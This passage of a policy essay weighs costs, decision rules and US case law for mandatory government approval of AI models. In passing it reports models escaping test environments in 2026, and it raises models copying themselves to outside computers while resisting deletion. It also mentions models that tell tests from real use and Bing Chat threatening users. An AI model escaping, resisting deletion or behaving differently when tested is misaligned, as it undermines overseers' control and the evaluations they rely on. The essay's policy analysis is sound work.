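Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a broader version of this calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade, would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a reduction of that size is worth $4.4 trillion to Americans at the values used above, or 11 times the cost.

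Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of counting all the people who might live in the future. Counting them would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, which a democratic government could not impose. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments do. The weak point of their case is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. A reader who doubts the estimate has no data to check it against. An argument for such a package also doesn't show that approval of AI models would be good value.

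The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the coming decade is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person.

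In Jones's model, society divides its output between consumption and reducing the risk. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. Spending is at the best level when people value the added chance of survival from another dollar as much as the consumption they would give up for it. Jones doesn't know how effective the spending would be, so he tries a wide range of assumptions. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national output a year can be justified even if future generations count for nothing.

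For the United States, 1% of output is around $300 billion, which is above the $215 billion ceiling implied by the superforecasters' estimate. The two results are compatible because Jones considers a larger risk that arrives much sooner. His model also assumes that spending reduces the risk. But an approval regime works mostly by forbidding things, and its main drawback may be that people miss out on benefits.

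### What delay would cost

Approval could be expensive even if the examiners cost little. Suppose it permanently kept AI-assisted medicine a year behind, and each year's progress would have saved another 10,000 American lives. That is one in 300 of the roughly three million American deaths each year. At $13 million each, the lost lives add $130 billion to the yearly cost. A regime that otherwise cost $50 billion a year would then have to remove 84% of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate, or 11% on the experts', to justify its cost.

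These deaths belong in the calculation as much as deaths from a catastrophe do. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones found that people should accept much more existential risk from AI if it would also lengthen their lives than if it would only make people richer. This is because extra income is worth less to people who already have plenty, while longer lives and a lower risk of extinction both improve survival.

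The expected delay depends on which models the rule covers. Medical researchers could keep using every model already on the market, and a rule limited to the few most capable new models would not cover most specialised medical tools. But if discoveries come from the newest models, even a narrow rule could delay much of the benefit. The figures of 10,000 lives and $50 billion are invented, and a serious proposal would need to estimate both.

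### Whether the value of a life stretches that far

Nobody could pay $4.4 × 10¹⁵, which is more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year, but the calculation doesn't depend on anyone paying it. A regime costing $50 billion a year costs each American $147, in return for lowering their chance of dying by 1 in 90,000. People make choices about risks of roughly this size when they buy safer cars or take dangerous jobs, and the $13 million is estimated from those choices. HSE likewise warns that its figure is not the value society would put on the life of a real person.

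The method fails for large reductions in risk. It implies that removing a 10% chance of death would be worth $1.3 million to each American, which is more than most of them have. Jones's model handles this better than simple multiplication, because in the model each further sacrifice hurts more as people grow poorer.

The other doubt is whether extinction is just a very large number of separate deaths. A worker who accepts danger money can expect his children to outlive him, so his wages don't measure what he would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once. Most people would presumably pay more for that, in which case $13 million is too low. Regulators have not agreed on how to adjust for this. HSE uses higher values for risks to which people seem especially averse. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving slightly more weight to deaths in one large accident than to the same number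 in small ones, but the 1986 goals concern the risk to an individual, regardless of how many die together.

### Measured failures and unmeasured ones

A more serious weakness in the comparison with ordinary regulation is that an estimate of extinction by AI is a degree of belief, with no tested components or past failures behind it. An aircraft engineer who claims a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can break the claim down into the failure rates of parts that other people have tested. Airliners then fly millions of hours, and any large error shows up as crashes. Someone who accepts the aviation standard is trusting a method with a long record, which gives them no reason to trust a survey of AI researchers.

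Nuclear power falls in between. Severe accidents are so rare that engineers have to calculate most of the risk from models. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. According to the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. Advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1987 of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk, because the data vary, the physics is imperfectly understood and no analysis covers everything.

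The 13-fold gap between the two nuclear plants was larger than the 8-fold gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters, but it shrank to a factor of two after recalculation. Nuclear engineers who disagree can go through each other's fault trees until they find the assumption responsible. The tournament's participants argued for months without converging in this way. Regulators can work with poor numbers, as they have for reactors, but the numbers for AI are poorer, and nobody yet has a good way to improve them.

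For these reasons, a legislature can't apply these thresholds to AI. HSE's tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 from a chemical plant and a surveyed risk of 1 in 2,600 from AI come from different kinds of evidence, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is over the limit. Courts have their own tests for how large a risk has to be and what can prove it.

But regulators also act where they have no usable probability. Aircraft evacuations can happen in so many ways that the FAA considers their probability impossible to determine, so it exempts escape equipment such as emergency lighting from the probability rules and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. HSE takes precautions against a danger it can't quantify if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. The reason can be that the danger resembles a known one, or that a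 sound theory, peer reviewed where necessary, explains how the harm would occur. HSE then works from credible scenarios, for example by assuming that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it.

Supporters of AI licensing can appeal to this practice without defending any particular probability of catastrophe. They would need to describe a credible series of steps leading to one, and the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 are evidence for the first step. Sceptics can accept those incidents and still dispute the later steps, as many of the superforecasters would.

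An approval regime also needs something for examiners to check. HSE has explained that Britain would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because in certain conditions its cooling water can turn to steam and speed up the nuclear reaction, which produces more heat and can make the reaction run out of control. An inspector can refuse that design without knowing how often such an accident would happen. An AI examiner could do the same only after researchers had found a property of models that is as clearly dangerous and a reliable way to test for it.

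## Choosing a policy when no probability is agreed

A regulator who acts on a credible scenario, as HSE does, still has to decide how much precaution it justifies. An expected-value calculation can't settle that without a probability, and a legislature has no agreed probability when one adviser says 0.01% and another says 10%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that need only the range of estimates.

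### One regime under three rules

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that its probability $p$ is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%. An approval regime would halve that probability but cause a loss of 5 units itself. The expected loss is $1000p$ without the regime and $5 + 500p$ with it, so the regime reduces the expected loss only if $p$ is above 1%.

Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein calls this kind of calculation break-even analysis. It sometimes settles the question without any probability. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. The AI regime is a harder case because its cost of 5 units falls within the range of its possible benefits, 0.05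 to 50 units.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, it rejects the regime. Everyone might die under either policy, and with the regime people would also have spent 5 units, so the worst outcome is −1,005 instead of −1,000. By this test, no costly policy that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out can ever be worthwhile. Supporters of precaution therefore have to apply maximin to the expected result at each end of the range:

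| | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | −0.1 | −100 | 45 |
| Regime | −5.05 | −55 | 4.95 |

The worst figure is −55 with the regime and −100 without it, so maximin now favours the regime.

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result possible if the risk had been known in advance. If a legislature adopts the regime and the risk turns out to be 0.01%, its regret is 4.95 units. If it does nothing and the risk turns out to be 10%, its regret is 45 units. The regime has the smaller maximum regret, so this rule also favors it.

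A third rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With a weight of $w$ on the worst case, the regime wins if

$$55w + 5.05(1-w) < 100w + 0.1(1-w), \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{4.95}{49.95} \approx 0.1.$$

Under a rule that weighs the best case against the worst, mandatory approval is the better choice if the worst case gets more than about a tenth of the weight. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, favors this rule because officials must decide which best and worst outcomes are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic the country should be in balancing them, and voters can understand those questions too.

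Averaging 0.01% and 10% with a tenth of the weight on the higher figure gives a risk of about 1%, the same threshold as before. In this example, choosing a weight still means choosing a probability.

Farber gives a reason why the weight might still differ from a person's best guess. In a well-known experiment, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that is half red and half blue, or from one with an unknown mixture of the two. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they have to bet on. This is inconsistent, because red and blue can't both make up less than half of the unknown urn. Farber thinks the same caution can be sensible outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger give very different answers, nobody understands the danger well, and the truth may lie outside both models.

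### Where the rules go wrong

Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", and a more expensive regime shows why. If the regime cost 49 units instead of 5, its worst case would be −99, and maximin would still favor it because the alternative's worst case is −100. The country would give up 49 units to improve its worst case by one. Minimax regret would reject this regime, as would the weighted rule unless the worst case got more than 98% of the weight.

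A stranger defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to speed up AI, which would gain 50 units if the risk is 0.01% and lose 200 if it is 10%. The programme's maximum regret is 145, so the rule rules it out. But the 50 units the country might have gained now count towards the regret of both other options, which makes the maximum regret 55.05 for the regime and 50.1 for doing nothing. The rule's choice therefore switches from the regime to doing nothing.

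All three rules also depend on who sets the range of estimates. A legislature that uses them can avoid deciding which expert is right, but it still has to decide which experts to take seriously. If the highest credible estimate were 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, the worst case would be −6.9 with the regime and −3.8 without it, and the regime would lose under all three rules.

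### Sunstein's conditions and Tokson's argument

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, made sense only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum she can be sure of, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. Stephen Gardiner, who built a precautionary principle on these conditions, compares an option that pays $100 or gets you shot with one that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

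Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Without that requirement, maximin would be even easier to exploit than expected value, since Pascal's mugger would only have to threaten something terrible enough. But as Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability.

Sunstein thinks the condition about gains is rarely met in politics, because the precautions people argue about usually cost a lot. He therefore proposes a looser test, under which maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and following the rule doesn't cause extremely large losses. He also points out that a country that spends heavily on every catastrophe it can't quantify may have nothing left for a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening.

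Sunstein was harsher in an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), which calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive in four circumstances. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance of it matters, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating it. The other two are "fat tails", where a very bad outcome is more probable than a merely bad one, and cases where nobody can assign probabilities at all. Sunstein warns that technology may also offer "miracles", enormous benefits with small or unknown probabilities, which officials can lose by considering only disasters.

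AI clearly meets the requirement of a terrible worst case. Sunstein says that eliminating every worst-case scenario from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a regime that delays a few models by some months, so whether AI passes his test depends on how much mandatory approval would hold back those gains. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

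Tokson is much less hesitant and calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin, because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He rejects a wait-and-see approach. He called California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, "a small step in the right direction". *Systemic Regulation of AI* (2024), which Tokson wrote with Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin, also defends maximin. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel lists licensing and advance review among the precautions.

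The three lawyers don't consider a large-scale AI calamity very likely, and they consider an existential one even less likely, so their argument can appeal to people who reject the high estimates. But Tokson also believes that experts can estimate the risk of extinction from precedents. If they can do so even roughly, a legislature has less reason to abandon expected value. He also concedes that regulation would be unjustified if officials judged that the benefits it impeded outweighed the harms. A strict follower of maximin couldn't concede that, so Tokson's position seems closer to Sunstein's conditions than to the rule he names.

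Past uses of the argument are a reason to be cautious about it. The philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power, and Gardiner applied his version to genetically modified crops. Sunstein thinks both examples now look "badly out of date". People who could imagine a catastrophe but couldn't estimate its probability have been too cautious before, though that doesn't make AI safe.

### When precaution is itself dangerous

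So far, the only harm the regime could do was waste money. Suppose it could also raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 12%, perhaps by giving the lead to a less careful developer. Its worst case would then be −5 − 120 = −125, compared with −100 without it, so the regime would no longer be the maximin choice.

Maximin would reject the regime however unlikely the backfire was. If the risk without the regime is known to be 10%, expected value still favours the regime unless the chance of a backfire exceeds 64%. The weighted rule also rejects the regime, at every weight, because the regime is now worse in both its best case (−5.05 against −0.1) and its worst. That rule ignores everything in between, including the possibility that the regime cuts a 10% risk to 5%. Minimax regret still favours the regime, since adopting it could turn out at most 25 units worse than doing nothing, while doing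 nothing could turn out 45 units worse than adopting it.

A legislator who says only that she wants to be careful therefore hasn't chosen a policy. Sunstein's complaint about the precautionary principle rests on this point. In its mild form, the principle is that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. It doesn't specify which measures to take. Versions of it appear in European and trade law.

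The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Releasing a powerful model and setting up an approval regime might each contribute to a catastrophe, so the principle forbids both, along with leaving the law as it is. Sunstein concludes in *The Paralyzing Principle* that universal precaution forbids "every imaginable step, including no step at all". The principle gives clear advice only to people who overlook one of the dangers. Maximin always produces an answer, but in this example the answer depends on a mere possibility.

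Sunstein accepts some precaution against catastrophe, and Farber describes several versions that he has proposed, from mildest to strictest. The mildest requires only that officials take very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stricter one treats precaution like insurance, for which people willingly pay more than their expected loss. Under this version, the right margin of safety depends on its price. The strictest tries to eliminate the worst case, and Sunstein would use it only sometimes.

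The insurance version works well in the example. A country willing to pay twice the expected loss it avoids would adopt the 5-unit regime at any risk above 0.5%, rather than 1%, but would adopt the 49-unit regime only if the risk was above 4.9%.

### What a legislature gains by waiting

Many people would rather learn more before choosing any rule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, which summarises the evidence and deliberately recommends no policy.

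Until 2023, US government guidance to agencies treated the dilemma similarly. It suggested delaying a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay and further study also had costs. Sunstein doubts that agencies can usually calculate whether a delay is worthwhile, because they lack the information they would be waiting for. A hypothetical case can still show what makes a delay worthwhile.

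Suppose the regime would run for ten years, with its costs and the risk spread evenly over them. The risk for the decade is either 0.01% or 10%, with an even chance of each, and a study lasting one year will reveal which. Compared with a legislature that already knew the answer, each policy has an expected loss:

| Policy | What can go wrong | Expected extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the study | A year without protection if the risk is 10% | 2.25 |
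| Adopt the regime for good | Ten years of needless cost if the risk is 0.01% | 2.48 |
| Adopt it now, repeal it if the risk is 0.01% | One year of needless cost | 0.25 |

Waiting is slightly better than a permanent regime, but one the legislature can repeal is about nine times better than waiting. This comparison depends on the study producing a clear answer and the legislature acting on it.

More study may not narrow the range of estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study, answering one of the questions most likely to bring the two sides together would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between them. Some of the evidence is also getting harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. If a year of study would leave the range unchanged, the legislature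 gains nothing by waiting for it.

Approval can also reduce what people learn, because some problems appear only when the public starts using a model. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules can't prevent harms nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. This argument is persuasive for harms that people can recover from, such as fraud or bad advice, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to learn.

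The best argument for acting before the evidence is complete is that a legislature can repeal a pointless rule but can't undo a catastrophe. But mandatory approval can do permanent harm too, though on a smaller scale. Patients can die while a useful system awaits approval, and a country that loses its lead in AI may not regain it.

The regime may be hard to remove. Companies that have paid for approval benefit when the rule keeps out new rivals, and officials rarely seek to abolish their own agency. People who would have benefited from blocked models don't know what they missed, so they don't campaign for repeal. A sunset clause would end the law unless the legislature renewed it. In the example, a legislature choosing between waiting and permanent adoption would gain more from a sunset clause that worked than from the whole study.

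### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

How much evidence to require became an open dispute in 2024 and 2025. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, similarly argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because major laws against poorly understood risks may do more harm than good.

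Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence prevents governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. For example, after users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before the launch that destroyed it.

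Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that the article they were answering didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Such ties are a reason to read the argument more carefully, but they don't refute it, and the same demand for evidence that delayed action on smoking could also prevent action against a danger that doesn't exist.

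Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information and usually cost little. Their 15 proposals include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

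Critics may fear that such reports will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

An approval regime combines process rules with substantive ones. Requiring developers to test a model and submit the results is a process rule, while the power to forbid its release is substantive. Casper and colleagues' argument for acting without firm evidence therefore applies to the testing requirement but not to the power to forbid release. On that power, they are closer to Bommasani's group than the tone of the exchange suggests.

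Bommasani's group has also come to want governments to help scientists form a consensus and to encourage testing before release, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers agree on, likewise backed reporting requirements that would produce evidence from frontier developers.

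The two sides still haven't agreed how much evidence would justify a veto. A legislature could settle that in advance by naming the findings that would make approval mandatory, such as a model copying itself to outside computers and resisting deletion. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen could support the same law. But the trigger has to be something examiners would detect before the damage was done.

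### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond better to new evidence. Policies that help even at negligible risk would avoid most of these difficulties.

Researchers at RAND have developed Robust Decision Making, a method for finding policies that hold up across many possible futures. Farber explains that analysts test each policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, identify the conditions in which it fails, then revise it and test it again. They also consider how a policy performs when things go well, which maximin ignores. The method can show which assumptions a proposal depends on, but someone still has to decide which assumptions are plausible.

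The approval regime in the example fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because at a risk of 0.01% it costs 5 units and saves 0.05. A programme to make ordinary software harder to hack might pass. If it cost 5 units, prevented 6 units of harm from everyday crime and removed a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, it would be better than doing nothing at every point in the range. It would therefore rank above inaction under all three rules and under expected value.

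If the risk is 10%, however, the programme still leaves an expected loss of 89 units, compared with 55 under the approval regime. The software programme is worth having, and the legislature can adopt both. Approval would then halve a risk that is already a tenth smaller, so it would justify its 5-unit cost if the original risk was above 1.1%, only slightly higher than the 1% threshold without the programme.

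## What courts let legislatures do when experts disagree

If a legislature requires approval of AI models, an AI company could challenge the law in court by arguing that nobody has proved the danger. American courts let Congress regulate a product while experts still disagree about its dangers. The courts demand better proof if the law restricts speech, and they hold government agencies to stricter standards than Congress. European law and trade law require a scientific assessment of the risk but not a scientific consensus.

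### Why disagreement rarely defeats an American statute

Most American laws on business face only rational-basis review, meaning a court upholds the law if it can think of a plausible reason for it. The government doesn't have to produce studies. In *FCC v. Beach Communications*, a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

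In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's 2023 ban on puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for minors with gender dysphoria. Tennessee's legislators had pointed to possible sterility and the lack of good long-term studies, although an international professional association's guidelines allowed the treatments. The families who sued argued that the same drugs might be just as risky for other conditions, for which Tennessee still allowed them. The Court answered that either the families or Tennessee might be right about the risks, and that the legislature was entitled to choose. It treated the debate among medical experts as a reason for the ban, which it said "responds directly to that uncertainty".

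Congress could defend an AI licensing law in the same way, by citing the spread of estimates. A company challenging the law would have to show that no plausible reason for it exists, and it would have no hope of doing so while the median AI researcher gives extinction or something comparably bad a 5% chance. The challenge would probably fail even if every expert accepted the superforecasters' 0.38%, because rational-basis review sets no minimum probability. Requiring licenses above a threshold of computing power would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but courts also tolerate imprecise lines under this standard.

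Courts have deferred to Congress on uncertain science even when a person's freedom was at stake. Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket, was found not guilty by reason of insanity, and spent longer in a mental hospital than the one year he could have served in prison. He argued that Congress had cited no research showing that people like him were likely to be dangerous again. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could act without such proof, and that scientific uncertainty was a reason for judges to defer to "reasonable legislative judgments". The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Jones had already committed a crime and could ask for his release at regular hearings, while an approval law would cover models that have not yet caused harm. But a company waiting for permission to sell a product also has a weaker claim than a person confined to a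 hospital.

In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the uncertainty was about harm that the law itself might do. Congress had banned one method of abortion without an exception for the woman's health, and doctors disagreed about whether that method was ever medically necessary. Congress had declared that a medical consensus supported the ban. The justices found no such consensus but still upheld the ban against a challenge to the law as a whole. So Congress would gain little by claiming that AI experts agree, and a company probably couldn't defeat a licensing law by showing that some experts expect it to backfire.

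The Harvard Law Review comment *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) criticised the Supreme Court's "blanket deference" to Congress in that case and argued that courts should intervene when the probability of harm is ascertainable. That exception would seldom help an AI company, because nobody can ascertain the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the estimates can't be checked. In court, that objection would help establish the uncertainty that gives Congress wide discretion, so it is better addressed to legislators.

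Judges defer partly because they presume that voters will eventually correct bad laws. That presumption is less reassuring for an approval regime, which may be hard to repeal, but courts apply it to business regulation in general and would probably make no exception for AI.

### If releasing a model counts as speech

The government has a much harder case to make when a law restricts speech because of its content. California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors, but conceded that it couldn't show a direct causal link between the games and harm. It asked the courts to accept its legislators' prediction, based on competing psychological studies, that such a link existed. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011). It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech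 is necessary to solve it. Uncertainty counted against California, so ambiguous proof wasn't enough.

California's studies mostly showed correlations, and the effects were tiny, such as some children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. The main researcher admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects. Justice Alito wrote that he wasn't sure whether video games differed from other media in ways that mattered constitutionally. The majority answered that his uncertainty meant California had lost.

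Expert disagreement thus helped Tennessee and hurt California. If strict scrutiny applied to AI licensing, the government could hardly use estimates as scattered as those from the 2022 tournament to prove an "actual problem." The researchers' 5% estimate would also be weak evidence because it reflects so little expertise on the risk. The government would do better to rely on a danger that examiners can demonstrate, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems.

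Courts have not settled whether strict scrutiny would apply. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

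Neither case concerned model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. People can read source code, but hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading weights. A developer might answer that the weights produce speech when someone runs the model. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Whether a law restricts speech may also depend on which activity it forbids. Publishing weights for anyone to download looks most like speech, selling access to a model less so, and training a model in a data centre least.

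Under intermediate scrutiny, the government may act on a prediction. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) required the harm to be real, not merely conjectural, but let Congress draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied and upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress feared that China's government would use the app to collect data on Americans, and the justices accepted this forecast without proof that it had already done so. The ruling is encouraging for supporters of AI licensing, but the justices stressed that it was narrow, and Congress was worried about a known adversary with a record of collecting such data.

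Mandatory approval also has a problem that a disclosure rule doesn't, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require a licence before someone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the justices required the censor to decide quickly and to bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. An AI approval regime normally puts the burden of proof on the developer, and approval may take months.

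The closest precedent on software has no legal force. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges struck down a rule that required a government licence to publish encryption source code abroad. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, the government relaxed the rule, and no final ruling followed.

### Why agencies have to prove more

Congress would probably leave many decisions under an approval law to an agency, which might determine which models need permission and how safe they must be. An agency has only the powers Congress gave it, so two agencies facing similar evidence can have different obligations if their statutes are worded differently.

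Congress had authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. When the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, manufacturers argued that it had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument. It held that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so either a lower risk of greater harm or a higher risk of lesser harm can justify action. The following year Congress rewrote the law to let the EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people.

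The judges in *Ethyl* relied on a 1975 decision by another appeals court. In that case, a mining company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. A medical theory suggested that swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but the evidence was inconclusive. The court held that this was enough to order the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to comply because the risk was fairly remote.

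A rule that lets severity offset low probability seems well suited to extinction risk. Without a limit, it would also be open to Pascal's mugging. In *Ethyl*, the limit was the quality of the agency's reasoning. The EPA could extrapolate from trends, imperfect data and unproven theories, but it could not act on hunches or wild guesses. Hinton has himself called catastrophe estimates wild guesses, which would be awkward for an agency that relied on his. The agency could more safely rely on test results and on the 2026 incidents in which models escaped from their test environments.

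The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost a similar case, partly because its statute was different. It had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in the Benzene case (1980). In the leading opinion, four justices held that OSHA should first have shown that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant" risk.

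The justices said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not "significant", but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour that contains 2% benzene might well be. They set no exact threshold and didn't require OSHA to calculate an exact probability. OSHA could risk erring on the side of too much protection if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported its assumptions.

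Judged by size alone, most AI estimates easily exceed the threshold. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100, the tournament's median forecasts imply a chance of extinction during a 45-year working life of about 1 in 460 according to the superforecasters and 1 in 58 according to the AI experts. The standing panel's lowest figure is closer to the threshold, but it covers less than five years. Its median expert gave a 0.08% chance, or 1 in 1,250, that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow.

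OSHA might also have been able to show that the risk was large enough. An industry witness had estimated that exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the same people worked there for 45 years, up to 15 would die, or 1 in 2,000. OSHA lost because it had never found that the risk was significant, and the justices expressed no opinion on whether the evidence could have supported that finding.

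The requirement that a significant risk be "more likely than not" is harder to satisfy for AI. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is 5%, as the worried experts estimate, and a 70% chance that it is one in 100,000. Her overall estimate is 1.5%, which is 15 times the one-in-a-thousand example. But she also thinks the risk is probably insignificant, so on a literal reading of the test she can't act. A court might accept her 1.5% as the risk, but the 1980 opinion doesn't settle how to treat an estimate that combines such different views.

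Congress could avoid this difficulty by writing an approval law that requires AI developers to prove their models are safe. The justices noted that Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a substance was safe, as it had for pesticides. OSHA's mistake was to shift the burden of proof without that authority. An agency would make a similar mistake if it required AI developers to prove safety under a general consumer-protection law.

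A statute's wording has mattered more since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress told an agency to block "unsafe" models without defining the term, a court could decide that a model is unsafe only if it will probably cause harm. The agency might then lose even if it had reasonably read "unsafe" to include a model with a 1% chance of causing extinction.

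Congress can still delegate such judgements. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may let an agency define a term, or may use flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". A court then checks that the agency has stayed within its authority and explained its decision rationally. An AI law could instruct the agency to weigh the severity of a harm against its probability, and to act on credible scenarios where no reliable probability exists. Congress would then be choosing the approach of *Ethyl* over that of the Benzene case.

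Congress's power to delegate also has limits. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against OSHA on separate grounds. Congress had never decided whether the cost of preventing deaths could justify tolerating a small risk of them, and he thought it could not leave that choice to an official. His colleagues didn't adopt this argument, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court again allowed Congress to delegate broadly if it provides an intelligible principle. An AI law that merely told an agency to approve "safe" models would still invite Rehnquist's objection. The law would be easier to defend if Congress stated which dangers count and whether the agency may consider the harm from delay.

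### Europe and world trade

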